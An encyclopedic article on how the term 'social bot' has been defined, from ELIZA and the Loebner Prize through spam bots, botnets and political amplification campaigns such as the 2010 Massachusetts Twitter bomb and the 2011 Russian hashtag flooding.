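# What counts as a social bot: changing definitions from chatbots to spam bots to automated accounts that pass for people

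## The word "bot" and the terms that grew around it

A social bot is, broadly, an automated actor that communicates on social media, but researchers disagree on a more specific definition. Some have used the term for programs that converse with one person, and some for machines that send messages to thousands. Since about 2010, many have used it for social media accounts that post, follow and reply in place of a human user. Anyone who wants to count bots, ban them or measure their effect on an election has to choose a definition first, and that choice affects the result.

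"Bot" already had several meanings by the time Facebook and Twitter appeared, and people still use all of them. Merriam-Webster's entry for *bot* lists separate senses for a robot, a program that performs repetitive tasks, a computer infected with such a program, and a program or game character that mimics a person.

### Programs, accounts and interfaces

People use "bot" to mean either a program or an account. A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. An account is the registered identity (a name, a profile, a list of followers) through which somebody acts on a service such as Facebook or Twitter, now X. Using one word for both is unfortunate, because one program can operate hundreds of accounts, and a person can use an account in the morning and leave a program to run it overnight. Other users see only the account and have to guess whether there is a program behind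 it.

A program usually controls an account through an API (application programming interface), a channel that a service opens so that software can do directly what a person does by clicking. In *Social Bots*, Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017) built a very simple Twitter bot to show how this works. One part, the listener, registers with Twitter's stream of public posts and receives those on chosen topics. Each post triggers a second part, the actuator, which replies to the post's author through another Twitter interface. Their version only greeted people, but with small changes it could return the weather forecast for a town mentioned in the post or confront the author with a fixed political statement. The basic framework needs no more than 30 lines of code, and they estimate that a moderately experienced programmer could write it in under an hour. The bot would not pass for a person,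 because it replies instantly and at all hours.

The same openness made Twitter the place where researchers studied bots. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) recounts how Twitter's API and early policies encouraged outside developers to automate accounts, which gave researchers bots to study. Academics could also collect posts through the API, which Facebook's public interface did not allow. As of 2018, virtually all studies of bot activity concerned Twitter, and the main exceptions were studies in which researchers released their own bots on Facebook. Even Twitter's data was incomplete. Grimme and colleagues cite an estimate that someone collecting posts through the API might receive anywhere from 1% to 40% of the relevant traffic, and Twitter dismissed academic findings, arguing that the API did not reflect what users actually saw.

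### From "robot" to the "bot kingdom"

The word "robot" first appears on the title page of Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R.*, according to the Internet Archive (2021). Science fiction writers later shortened it to "bot". The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *bot* entry comes from a 1969 story by Richard C. Meredith, in which "the 'bots" put a wounded man into cold-sleep. In 1977, a Gregory Benford character explained the word as "slang for robot". These bots were physical machines. The use of "bot" for software spread through computer networks. On Internet Relay Chat, a text-chat system that began in Finland in the late 1980s, a bot was a program that could sign on by itself and interact with servers and other users, unsupervised once it was running.

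In 1997 the journalist Andrew Leonard published *Bots: The Origin of New Species*, which Gorwa and Guilbeault treat as an early example of the confusion over the term. Leonard's "bot kingdom" includes programs that copy or index web pages, chatbots that converse through a text window, and the automated characters of multi-user dungeons, text-based games that many people played at once over a network. A review, Publishers Weekly's *Bots the Origin of New Species* (1996), also lists gamebots, cancelbots, mailbots and annoybots. Leonard's own definition, "a software version of a mechanical robot" (quoted in the book description in LibraryThing's *Bots*), excludes very little.

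Leonard traced bots back to 1963, when, according to the summary of his book in Dena's *Bots, Demons & Dolls* (2005), Fernando Corbató's team at MIT wrote a process that endlessly scanned an IBM computer for files that had changed since its last scan. The team named it a daemon, after the spirit that Socrates claimed as a companion. Leonard calls it the "ur-bot", while granting that many programmers would scoff, and describes the bot family tree as "a confused and contradictory plant". His bots are more alike in how they run than in what they are for. Stern's *Bots*, a review for the technology site Slashdot, reduced the category to any long-lived software process that runs with little or no human input. Taken literally, that would include most of the software that keeps a server running.

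Leonard recognized that the same kind of program could do good or harm. Kirkus Reviews (1997) thought his best example was Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. One bot there moderated a group on Russian culture that off-topic and abusive posts had swamped. Another mass-deleted messages about minority groups, chiefly Jews and Asians.

A stricter test already existed for a different term, "autonomous agent". *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system within an environment that senses it and acts on it, over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally change what it will read next, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that watched the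 typist and corrected mistakes on the fly might pass. A thermostat also passes, which Franklin and Graesser accept as a risk of defining the term.

Later writers on bots rely on this paper. Gorwa and Guilbeault, for example, cite it for the general idea of a bot as an automated agent on an online platform. But the paper's definition of an agent fits bots only loosely. A script that posts one line from a prepared list every hour senses nothing, and its posts don't affect what it posts next, so it looks much more like the payroll program than like an agent. Yet a researcher counting automated Twitter accounts would certainly count the account it runs. A program that indexes the web easily meets the definition, because it uses the links on each page it fetches to determine where it goes next.

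### Crawlers, and computers that somebody else controls

Such indexing programs are called web crawlers. A crawler downloads a page, stores or indexes its contents, and follows its links to other pages. Search engines depend on crawlers. In the 1990s people called them robots, spiders, wanderers, worms, walkers or knowbots, and some had "bot" in their names, such as Polybot and IRLBot. A badly written crawler could overwhelm a site by requesting too many pages at once, and many site owners did not want everything indexed. To address these problems, Martijn Koster devised the robot exclusion protocol, under which a site owner lists the parts of the site that crawlers should avoid in a text file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, and Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports complaints from software developers that AI companies' crawlers do.

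A crawler reads pages and addresses nobody. It is a bot in the plainest sense of the word and has nothing social about it.

Security researchers, meanwhile, gave "bot" a largely unrelated meaning. In their papers from the 2000s, a bot is a computer infected with malicious software that lets a stranger control it remotely, usually without the owner's knowledge. Many such computers under one controller form a botnet, which can send spam or flood a website with requests until it stops responding. Bot counts in these papers are therefore counts of infected computers. Social media researchers later borrowed "botnet" for a group of automated accounts under one operator, so the reported size of a botnet may be a number of computers or a number of accounts, depending on the field.

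### One-to-one and one-to-many

Grimme and colleagues sort the bots that do communicate by the kind of communication they engage in. Chatbots engage in one-to-one communication, in which a single user types or speaks and the program answers. Spam bots engage in one-to-many communication, spreading an advertisement, a message or a fraudulent link to a large audience without involving the recipients. Grimme and colleagues count both as social bots because they use "social bot" as an umbrella term for fully or partly automatic agents that pursue some purpose through "one- or many-sided communication in online media".

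Grimme and colleagues' definition requires a human on the receiving end. It excludes Wikipedia programs that correct typos and add links, since these work silently on content. It also excludes game bots, which stand in for a player, and programs that negotiate service contracts with other programs. It includes Apple's Siri and a help-desk bot on a company's private website, because it covers all online media. The definition is broad enough to put a phone assistant and a propaganda account under one heading, and Grimme and colleagues themselves conclude that discussions of bots' influence on people need more precise terms.

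Still, the division between bots that address one person and bots that address many fits the history quite well. Programs that converse date from the 1960s, while bulk senders date from the spread of email and the web. For a long time, different people built and studied the two kinds. Social media made the line harder to draw. A reply on Twitter addresses one person, but anyone can read it, so even the 30-line greeting bot does a little of both. According to Grimme and colleagues, political bots can search for public conversations by keyword and then join or flood them.

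The division also does not account for deception. A labelled customer-service bot and an account with an invented name and someone else's photograph may both talk to one person at a time, but most people would want to treat them differently.

### Words for false identities

Several terms describe who or what controls an account. A sybil, in computer security, is one of many false identities controlled by a single party; the name comes from a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. A sockpuppet is a false identity that a person runs by hand. "Troll" originally meant someone who provokes strangers online for amusement. Since the mid-2010s, journalists have also used it for people who run political sockpuppets, often for pay, such as the staff of the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg. A cyborg is an account that mixes automated and human activity in any proportion.

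Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Some researchers extend "sockpuppet" to automated accounts because those also impersonate people. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that Polish speakers generally use "troll" and "bot" interchangeably for manipulation, whether or not software is involved, and that American and British commentators did much the same with "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" after 2016. They propose keeping "social bot" for automated accounts and "sockpuppet" for those that people control by hand. That seems sensible, though it depends on being able to tell whether an account is automated.

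They also find that "socialbot" and "social bot" have different meanings. "Socialbot" comes from security research, where a 2011 paper by Boshmaf and colleagues described automated accounts that take on a fabricated identity, infiltrate a network of real users and spread malicious links or advertisements. A socialbot in this sense is an adversary by definition, and security researchers often call it a sybil as well. Social scientists use the broader term "social bot" for programs that produce content and interact with people on social media, often with the added condition that they mimic human users. These programs can be harmless or useful.

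The spelling helps when reading older papers, but it is not reliable. *The socialization of early Internet bots* (Latzko-Toth, 2017) appeared in the social science collection *Socialbots and Their Friends*, whose publisher's description uses the one-word form for any bot built to appear human. Graham and Ackland also use the one-word form in a chapter on how socialbots might promote democratic deliberation, which suggests that they don't mean an adversary.

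### "Half of web traffic is bots"

Writers on social bots often open with the claim that bots generate half of all web traffic. Gorwa and Guilbeault objected in 2018 that this figure came from security and hosting companies, and that the bots in it were mostly crawlers and similar programs with no presence on any social platform. Woolley's *Bots and Computational Propaganda* (2020) still gives the 50% figure, then an estimate of up to 20 million bot accounts on Twitter, then Facebook's statement that 3–4% of its accounts were "fake". The first number is a share of traffic, the second a count of automated accounts, and the third a share of false accounts, some of which people may run by hand.

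The automated share of web traffic has since risen. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, puts it at more than 53% in 2025, up from 51% the year before (*Bad Bot Report 2026*, 2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported 57.5% in June 2026, measured as a share of requests for HTML pages (Cloudflare Radar, *Worldwide Overview*). In September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reported that more than half of the traffic to its customers' sites was still automated, and that AI agents, programs that browse on a user's behalf, were the fastest-growing part.

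The description of the figure as "mostly crawlers" needs some updating. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports the same Imperva research, which classes 40% of all traffic as malicious automation, including attempts to take over people's accounts. Cloudflare's 2025 list of bots, which FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) reproduces, included search crawlers and programs that check whether a site is online, as well as password attacks and spam. Cloudflare then put bots at around 30% of web traffic. The two Cloudflare numbers may not count the same thing, so the gap between them may not all be growth.

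All of these figures count requests, which programs can make easily. Tech Times gives the example of a person shopping for a camera, who might open five tabs, while an agent on the same errand can fetch thousands of pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views and 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic, so the share depends a good deal on what is measured. Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online* points out that people remain well ahead in time spent in apps, streaming and scrolling feeds. An automated account that posts ten times a day adds almost nothing to any of the traffic totals, however many people read it.

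## The bot as a program that converses with one person

In the oldest sense that researchers now give the word, a bot is a program that converses with a person. The person types something, the program answers, and people judge it by its answers. It needs no account, followers or audience. Grimme and colleagues quote a definition of a chatbot that requires only "a software system, which can interact or 'chat' with a human user" in a language such as English.

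In 1950, before such programs existed, the English mathematician Alan Turing described a test for them, the imitation game, which most people now know as the Turing test. *History of Alice*, an account of a later chatbot, follows Susan Sterrett in distinguishing two versions. The version on the first page of Turing's paper has three human players: a man, a woman, and an interrogator who exchanges text messages with both and has to work out which is which. In the familiar version, the interrogator has to tell a person from a computer.

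Shieber (1994) explains the reasoning behind the Turing test in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. In practice, people can judge intelligence only from behaviour, and everyone accepts that humans are intelligent because of how they converse. So a machine should also count as intelligent if nobody can tell its conversation from a human's. Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for intelligence, since an intelligent machine might converse in a way that reveals it is a machine. Turing predicted that by 2000 the average interrogator would identify the computer correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. The interrogator knows that one of the two respondents is a machine and is free to ask anything.

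### How ELIZA produced a reply

Most histories of chatbots start with Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which ran at MIT in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to a shared computer and pressed return twice, and the machine typed a reply. Weizenbaum's paper *ELIZA* (1966) explained the procedure in enough detail for anyone to copy it.

ELIZA read the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50. Some keywords outranked others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. A reply based on "I" would be something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum thought people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, so he ranked that word higher, and ELIZA could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of".

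Each keyword had one or more decomposition rules, which are patterns for splitting a sentence into pieces. The rule (0 YOU 0 ME) fits any sentence that ends in "me" and has "you" somewhere before it, because a 0 stands for any number of words. Each pattern had reassembly rules, which are templates for the reply. In (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), the 3 marks where the program puts the third piece of the user's sentence.

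If someone types "On Sundays you ignore me", the pattern splits the sentence into "On Sundays", "you", "ignore" and "me", and ELIZA replies "What makes you think I ignore you". The user answers, "Well, everybody does." ELIZA discards text before a comma if it has found no keyword there, so it drops "Well" and responds to "everybody" with "Who in particular are you thinking of". If the user then types "The neighbours", neither word is in the dictionary, so ELIZA gives a stock remark such as "Please go on", or sometimes a reply it prepared from an earlier sentence. It produces all of these replies without any representation of what the words mean.

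The keywords and rules made up a script, which Weizenbaum kept separate from the program so that a new script could change ELIZA's subject or even its language. Scripts already existed in Welsh and German. The best known made ELIZA respond roughly like a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of two-person conversation in which one party can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA could therefore seem to understand the patient as long as its replies didn't undermine that assumption.

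*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) concludes that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret each other, not as a chatbot. Pamela McCorduck's history of artificial intelligence says that he intended to simulate or caricature a therapist, but Shrager gives more weight to the full title of the 1966 paper, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. Shrager seems right about the purpose, but the purpose doesn't explain much about ELIZA's fame, which came from people talking to it. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025), which Shrager co-wrote, still calls it the world's first chatbot. The team found a printout of the original code in Weizenbaum's archive and ran it again on an emulated IBM 7094.

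### The Loebner Prize

In the early 1970s the psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. Slater (2022), in *Chatbots*, stresses that Colby wanted to model how people hold irrational beliefs and had no interest in beating the Turing test. Even so, his team ran what may have been the first controlled experiment modelled on that test. They gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart. Psychiatrists expect abrupt changes of subject from a paranoid patient, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum parodied PARRY by describing a model of an autistic patient that never responded and would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

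The first public contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, who made theatre equipment in New York, had set up a yearly prize for the most human-like program, with $100,000 reportedly in reserve for the first to pass Turing's test in full. According to Shieber, who was a referee, ten judges with no special knowledge of computing spent about seven minutes at a terminal with each of six programs and two people. Four people were planned, but equipment failed. The organizers, a committee that included Weizenbaum, were sure that no program could pass the full test, so they limited each conversation to one topic and forbade "trickery or guile". Each judge ranked the eight from least to most human and marked where they thought the computers ended and the people began.

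On average, the judges ranked the two people as more human than any program. But five of the ten judges took the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a person, and judges mistook a program for a person eight times in all. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was talking about Shakespeare, for a computer, one of them reasoning that no human would know that much about him.

Some of those errors came from the contest's design. The judges knew that at least two of the eight were human, and exactly two were, so any judge who mistook a person for a computer also had to mistake a computer for a person. Robert Epstein, who organized the event, replied that this could have forced only two of the errors, and that three of the five judges whom Weintraub fooled had ranked his program above at least one of the humans. Shieber's better objection concerns the topic. Weintraub had entered his program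 under "whimsical conversation", so no reply, however senseless, could count against it. Shieber thought this clever use of the rules deserved to win, but also gave good reason to doubt that the contest measured anything. Later entrants were also frank about their methods. Jason Hutchens, whose program did best in 1996, called his account *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997).

### Chatterbots in company

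Gorwa and Guilbeault write that early conversation programs only "eventually" became known as bots. Weizenbaum called ELIZA a program, and Shrager notes that nobody called it a chatbot in the 1960s because the term dates from the mid-1990s. People seem to have taken the word "bot" for these programs from text-based games.

Players of multi-user dungeons (MUDs) already used "'bot" as slang for a software character when Foner (1993) studied one called Julia in *What's An Agent, Anyway?* Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University wrote Julia, which had been running on MUDs since January 1990, and entered it for the Loebner Prize. His own paper, *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* (Mauldin, 1994), has the new word "chatterbot" in its title. Figueroa-Torres (2025), in *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology*, credits Mauldin's program with popularizing "chatbot" and dates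 the program to 1994, but that is the date of the paper.

Julia used ELIZA's technique with many more patterns. Foner calls its parser "barely more complicated than ELIZA's" in some ways. It looked for strings such as "are", "you" and "robot" in that order, and picked an evasive answer more or less at random. Unlike ELIZA, Julia logged in as any player would, walked from room to room, and spoke aloud to everyone present unless someone whispered to it. It gave directions, repeated what it had heard other players say, and carried messages for people who were offline, at one point 144 for 98 players. To avoid becoming a pest, it generally ignored talk that did not mention its name.

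Julia, one of the first programs to be called a "chatterbot", was part of a group of players, and the group affected whether it fooled anyone. One player, whom Foner calls Barry, spent 13 days trying to seduce Julia. He wondered several times how it typed so fast, and finally asked the other players, who told him it was "macros". When a colleague of Foner's tried the game, about half the players she met went out of their way to warn her that Julia was artificial. Experienced players also tried to spot bots without speaking to them. Bots usually reconnected first after a server crash, so players looked for the name that had been online longest, in what they called the "'bot spot". On one server, though, that name belonged to a human friend of Foner's, whose software had automatically reconnected him ten seconds before a real bot.

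Mauldin had to change Julia for the Loebner contest. When a judge asked its age, it gave the true answer, one year and ten months. Mauldin then added a "contest mode" in which it claimed to be 21. The true answer did no harm in the game, where players found Julia useful whether or not they knew what it was, but a judge with a transcript would count that answer as a failure.

Other programs of the period spoke to groups less politely. Internet Underground's *Invasion of the Internet Imposters* (1996) describes "Mark V. Shaney", which in the mid-1980s shuffled fragments of other people's messages into new posts for a singles discussion group. It also describes the "Zumabot", which searched thousands of Usenet posts for keywords and replied publicly with abuse and propaganda about Armenia. Because "Turkey" was a keyword, the abuse surged every Thanksgiving. Like ELIZA, the Zumabot matched keywords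 and sent prepared replies, but it did so to hundreds of strangers a day. The same article explains that to MUD players a bot is a program that logs in and "pretends to be a human being", which is close to what many researchers would mean by "social bot" 15 years later.

### Are chatbots social bots?

Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015) open *The Rise of Social Bots*, their survey of automated accounts, with Turing, ELIZA and the Loebner Prize, which makes the chatbot look like the social bot's ancestor. They say social media give people new incentives to build human-like programs and new things to imitate, such as a network of friends and a daily rhythm of posting. They define a social bot as a program that produces content and interacts with people on social media, trying to emulate and perhaps alter their behaviour.

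Some social media bots descend from ELIZA. Julia and the Zumabot used its method, and bots that search social media for keywords and answer the posts they find still do something similar. But a script that posts on a timer does not derive from ELIZA, and Ferrara and colleagues also say that early social media bots mainly posted content automatically.

Tests for telling programs from people have also changed, even when they keep Turing's name. In an "Online Social Turing Test" that Ferrara and colleagues describe, hired workers judged whether accounts on Facebook and the Chinese network Renren were fake by looking at their profiles, without exchanging a word with them. Automated detectors use evidence about an account's network, profile, friends, timing, wording and emotional tone, none of which shows whether the account can answer a question. Most social bots have been grouped with ELIZA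 only in retrospect. They share with it the worry, much older than Twitter, that people may not be able to tell a program from a person.

Researchers who agree that chatbots and social bots share an ancestry still disagree about whether chatbots are social bots. Grimme and colleagues use "social bot" as an umbrella term that includes even phone assistants, and they call the chatbot "the most popular type of a social bot". *Bots and Computational Propaganda* nearly treats the terms as synonyms in the phrase "social bots (sometimes called chat bots)". According to Grimme and colleagues, Simon Hegelich instead describes social bots as hidden actors with a political agenda and explicitly separates them from chatbots and assistants.

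The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, which advises the German parliament, also separates social bots from chatbots. It defines social bots as software that pretends to be a real person and tries to influence opinion. Whether Julia counts as a social bot therefore depends on the definition. It meets Grimme and colleagues' definition because it communicated with people online. It does not meet Hegelich's or the Office's because, although it pretended to be a woman from Pittsburgh, it had no political agenda and was not trying to change anyone's opinions.

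Defining social bots by purpose fits the cases that worry parliaments and excludes help-desk programs, but purpose is hard to observe. In a paper for a committee meeting in January 2017, the Office of Technology Assessment held that social bots differ from chatbots and assistants only in their aims. If so, an owner could turn a chatbot into a social bot by rewriting only a few of its replies.

Gorwa and Guilbeault avoid this problem by looking at what the programs do. They find that most chatbots "remain functionally separate" from typical social media bots, because they sit in a messaging app or on a company's site and answer whoever writes to them. They allow for exceptions such as Tay, a Microsoft program that chatted with Twitter users in 2016. Slater recounts that Tay was producing neo-Nazi material within hours and that Microsoft withdrew it. For the bots of 2018, theirs is the most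 convincing of the three answers, because an outsider can check what a program does. It will be less convincing now that language models can run accounts that both converse and post.

### What a transcript leaves out

Studies that treat a bot as a conversation partner pair one program with one person, record their conversation in a transcript, and have a judge decide how good or how human the bot is. Commercial developers have kept this setup but replaced the judge with a metric. Slater quotes a Microsoft team that measures a social chatbot's success in "conversation-turns per session", or how long one user keeps talking.

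In *Beyond Dyadic Interactions*, Seering, Luria and colleagues (2019) measured how common it was to assume that a chatbot talks with one person at a time. They searched a database of computing literature for "bot", "chatbot" and three variants, and kept papers whose main contribution concerned text programs designed to interact with people. They excluded about three quarters of the results for "bot" because those papers dealt with botnets and other malicious software that did not chat. Of the 104 papers left, 91 treated the chatbot as a partner for one person at a time, six dealt with programs that broadcast to many people, six dealt with programs in group conversations, and one fitted no single category. They also collected 130 released chatbots and classed 103 as one-to-one, 14 as broadcasting and 13 as group bots. They warn against relying on the proportions among the released chatbots,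 since they picked these examples to show the range of types.

Seering and colleagues' broadcasting category includes a study of a Twitter botnet active during the Syrian uprising and work on telling Twitter bots from humans. They therefore classify some social bots as chatbots, while Grimme and colleagues classify chatbots as social bots.

They found no research chatbots designed to be members of a community, only ones designed as tools. Part of the reason is technical, since a program talking with one person can speak when that person stops, but in a group it has to work out whose turn it is. Outside research, chatbots sometimes did become community members. On the streaming site Twitch, a program that transcribed speech became a prominent member of several communities, whose members grew fond of its successes and failures with their specialist vocabulary.

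The count is from 2019, before the current generation of language models, so it can't show how many chatbots now work in groups. The one-to-one picture persists in at least some recent work. Figueroa-Torres objects to histories that run in a straight line from ELIZA to language models, and proposes studying chatbots as objects of research, as commercial tools and as partners in intimate life. None of these three categories is specifically for chatbots in group conversations.

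The one-to-one design leaves out most of what matters to someone interested in influence. A transcript of what a program told one person doesn't show whether it told 10,000 others the same thing, who else was reading, or whether several accounts were working together. Barry couldn't answer his question after 13 days of conversation with Julia, but the other players could answer it at once because they had all met Julia. An account that only reposts other people's messages produces no conversation, so there is no transcript to give a judge.

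## The bot as a sender of messages to many

Other researchers have focused more on how many people a program reaches than on how well it converses. In this sense, a bot is a program that lets one operator send a message to thousands of people at almost no cost, whether or not anybody replies. Ferrara (2019), in *The History of Digital Spam*, attributes the spread of junk email to the internet's "unparalleled scalability, and unprecedented reach" at a tiny fraction of what the same campaign would cost by traditional means.

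This definition has a good economic basis. When reaching another 100,000 people costs almost nothing, a spammer can make money even if almost everybody ignores the message. The program doesn't need to understand anything or pass for a person in conversation, so the Turing test is a poor measure of how much harm it can do.

Ferrara dates the first digital spam to 1978, when the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new system to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised its immigration services to more than 6,000 Usenet groups at once. The firm went out of business, and in 1997 the Supreme Court of Tennessee disbarred one of its partners, Laurence Canter, partly because of the advertising. Ferrara lists social bots as a later type of spam, starting in 2010, after junk email, fake reviews and unwanted text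 messages. *The Rise of Social Bots*, on which he was the lead author, introduced them with Turing and ELIZA.

### From hijacked computers to accounts

Bulk senders began as scripts that spammers wrote to post their messages faster. Gorwa and Guilbeault recount that "spambot" then came to mean a hijacked computer, which is how security researchers used "bot". Botnets such as Storm and Grum consisted of hundreds of thousands of these computers and could send billions of emails a day. Using so many machines also made the spam harder to stop, since a mail service can easily block one computer that sends a million messages.

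Another kind of spambot crawled from site to site, looking for pages that accepted comments and posting its message on each one. Spammers often wrote these bots to target particular software, such as the blogging tool WordPress. Similar crawlers collected email addresses for later use. Gorwa and Guilbeault classify all of these programs as crawlers, which they consider functionally distinct from social bots.

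Social networks generally require people to register before they can post, so spammers created profiles on MySpace and then Twitter, and "spambot" came to mean an account. Some spammers automated their profiles and others ran them by hand. People call a spam profile a bot because of what it posts, whereas a hijacked computer or a comment program is a bot because of how it works. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, says that people, software or both can control promotional accounts.

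Hijacking continued after spammers moved to accounts. A review by the Social Science Research Council describes a study of attacks on Twitter's list of trending topics in Turkey. The attackers gained access to ordinary people's accounts and posted from them intermittently, sometimes without the owners noticing. This in effect turned the accounts into cyborgs. The attackers got their chosen keywords onto the list in 90% of cases.

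### Making other people's messages louder

Email spammers have to write to people directly, but on social media an operator can also make someone else's message more visible. Accounts used this way are called amplifiers. Reposting a message shows it to the amplifier's followers. Reposts and likes also raise the totals displayed beside the message, which can lead the service's software to show it to more people. Following an account makes its owner look popular. According to Ferrara's 2022 survey, purchased followers are often inactive or nearly so, apart from following their customers and occasionally reposting or liking the customers' posts.

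An account can amplify a message without having an audience of its own. In December 2009, Google started placing recent tweets near the top of its search results. *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (Mustafaraj and Metaxas, 2017) describes how, during an election campaign the next month, accounts supporting one candidate or the other kept repeating the same tweets to hold them there. The repetition would have annoyed their followers, but the aim was to reach people searching on Google.

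One of the first known political uses of automated accounts came in the same campaign, a special election for the US Senate in Massachusetts. On 15 January 2010, four days before the vote, somebody created nine Twitter accounts within 15 minutes. They had names such as "CoakleyAgainstU", after the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley. In 138 minutes the accounts sent 929 tweets to 573 users, all linking to a website registered the same day. The site used a recording of Coakley out of context to support the false claim that she opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms.

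New accounts start with no followers, so almost nobody would have seen ordinary tweets from these nine. The operators instead addressed each tweet to a particular user, choosing people who were already discussing the election. Of the recipients, 96% had tweeted about the race in the preceding four hours, and 143 reposted the message. One of them, the journalist John Carney, commented, "Wow! Political Tweetbots!" Twitter suspended the accounts. Mustafaraj and Metaxas noticed the attack only because they were already collecting all tweets that named either candidate.

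They put the audience at 61,732 users, but this is the number of people who followed the 143 reposters, and many of them probably never saw the message. Coakley lost, and Science News reported that it was impossible to say whether the attack had influenced the result. The source of the attack is also uncertain. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012) attributes it to a Republican group, while Mustafaraj and Metaxas later called the Twitter accounts anonymous.

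The nine accounts reached only 573 people directly, and any wider audience came through other people's reposts. Mustafaraj and Metaxas describe the method in five steps: register a website, create anonymous accounts, find a community interested in the topic, send its members the link, and wait for them to spread it. None of these steps requires software. They found the same five steps in 2016, when people in Macedonia used fictitious Facebook profiles to post fake news in groups for American voters and earned money from advertising. Metaxas's definition of a "Twitter bomb", quoted in Wellesley College's *Computer Scientists Study False Information on Twitter* (2012), mentions many accounts and many unsolicited tweets in a short time, but not automation.

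### Flooding a conversation

In December 2011, Russians protested against the results of a parliamentary election, first in Moscow's Triumfalnaya Square and then on Twitter, where they used hashtags to organize their discussion. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, by Thomas, Grier and Paxson, reports that 25,860 fraudulent accounts posted 440,793 tweets to 20 of these hashtags on 5 and 6 December, at a peak rate of 1,846 a minute. Some of the tweets were partisan jeers, and many made no sense. The paper calls this "message dilution", because the aim was to post so much that people could no longer find the real discussion.

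The attackers, whom Thomas and colleagues could not identify, used the spam industry's suppliers. Nearly all the accounts had email addresses from the Russian provider mail.ru, and their registration details followed four patterns. When the researchers looked for the same patterns across Twitter, they found 975,283 accounts, 80% of which had no friends, followers or tweets. They concluded that a seller had probably registered accounts in bulk and that the attackers had bought some of them. The attackers also seem to have used hijacked computers around the world. Blacklists for spam or malicious software included 39% of the internet addresses involved, and only 1% of the logins came from Russia, compared with 56% for ordinary users in the discussion. The attack therefore involved bots in both the security sense, hijacked computers, and the social media sense, the false accounts those computers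 ran.

Thomas and colleagues call these accounts "spam accounts", though nobody was selling anything. They identified the accounts mainly through Twitter's internal spam detector, which looked for behavior such as posting duplicates or using many hashtags. The detector had suspended 24,203 of the accounts, and the researchers added 1,657 with matching registration details. The evidence that an account was a bot was therefore mostly that it behaved like a spammer. The attack worked less well on people whose searches ranked tweets by relevance, because those results contained 53% fewer of the bots' tweets.

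### Four types of political bot

*Computational Propaganda in Canada* (McKelvey and Dubois, 2017) draws on social media data, news articles and interviews to identify four types of bot in Canadian politics. Amplifiers are accounts that game digital systems to promote a message, and dampeners are accounts that suppress information. The other two types are benign. Transparency bots disclose information to the public, and servant bots help maintain services and infrastructure. According to *Political bots*, a page from Dubois's research group, PolCommTech, one of the study's cases was @gccaedits, which reported anonymous Wikipedia edits made from Canadian government networks.

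Asked whether bots were influential in Canada, McKelvey and Dubois answered "Maybe."

The typology is useful because it includes helpful bots, which the history of spam leaves out. But it classifies bots by what their activity achieves, and the same activity can achieve different things. The Russian accounts suppressed a discussion by adding to it. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Dubois gave the example of messages to new Canadians, who vote less than other citizens. A campaign could discourage them from voting by amplifying a message that told them not to vote or by dampening one that encouraged them to. Servant bots don't have to send messages to anyone, so they fit the broad meaning of "bot" better than they fit a definition based on reach.

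### Catching spammers with decoys

Researchers who think of bots as bulk senders can look for them by setting up decoy accounts for them to contact. In *Seven Months with the Devils*, Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011) ran 60 such accounts, or honeypots, on Twitter from 30 December 2009 to 2 August 2010. The decoys posted random messages and did not behave like ordinary users. Lee and colleagues reasoned that no one who obeyed Twitter's rules would have reason to follow or message the decoys, so they treated every account that did so as a suspected "content polluter".

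They report catching 36,000 accounts, but this total appears to include repeats, since 5,773 accounts followed more than one decoy and one followed 27. Removing duplicates left 23,869 accounts. Twitter eventually suspended 5,562 of these, on average 18 days after a decoy had caught them.

That left about three quarters of the accounts, which might have belonged to innocent users. Lee and colleagues used software to group the accounts by similarity and examined the larger groups by hand. Some accounts posted nearly identical tweets, and others added strangers' usernames so that the tweets would reach people who did not follow them. A third kind mixed advertisements with ordinary remarks. One of these, with 33,315 followers, complained about being overcharged for lunch in between advertisements for Twitter marketing tools. "Friend infiltrators" followed many people, relied on them to follow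 back out of courtesy, and started spamming once they had an audience. The link that the caught accounts posted most often was to a site selling software for running Twitter bots.

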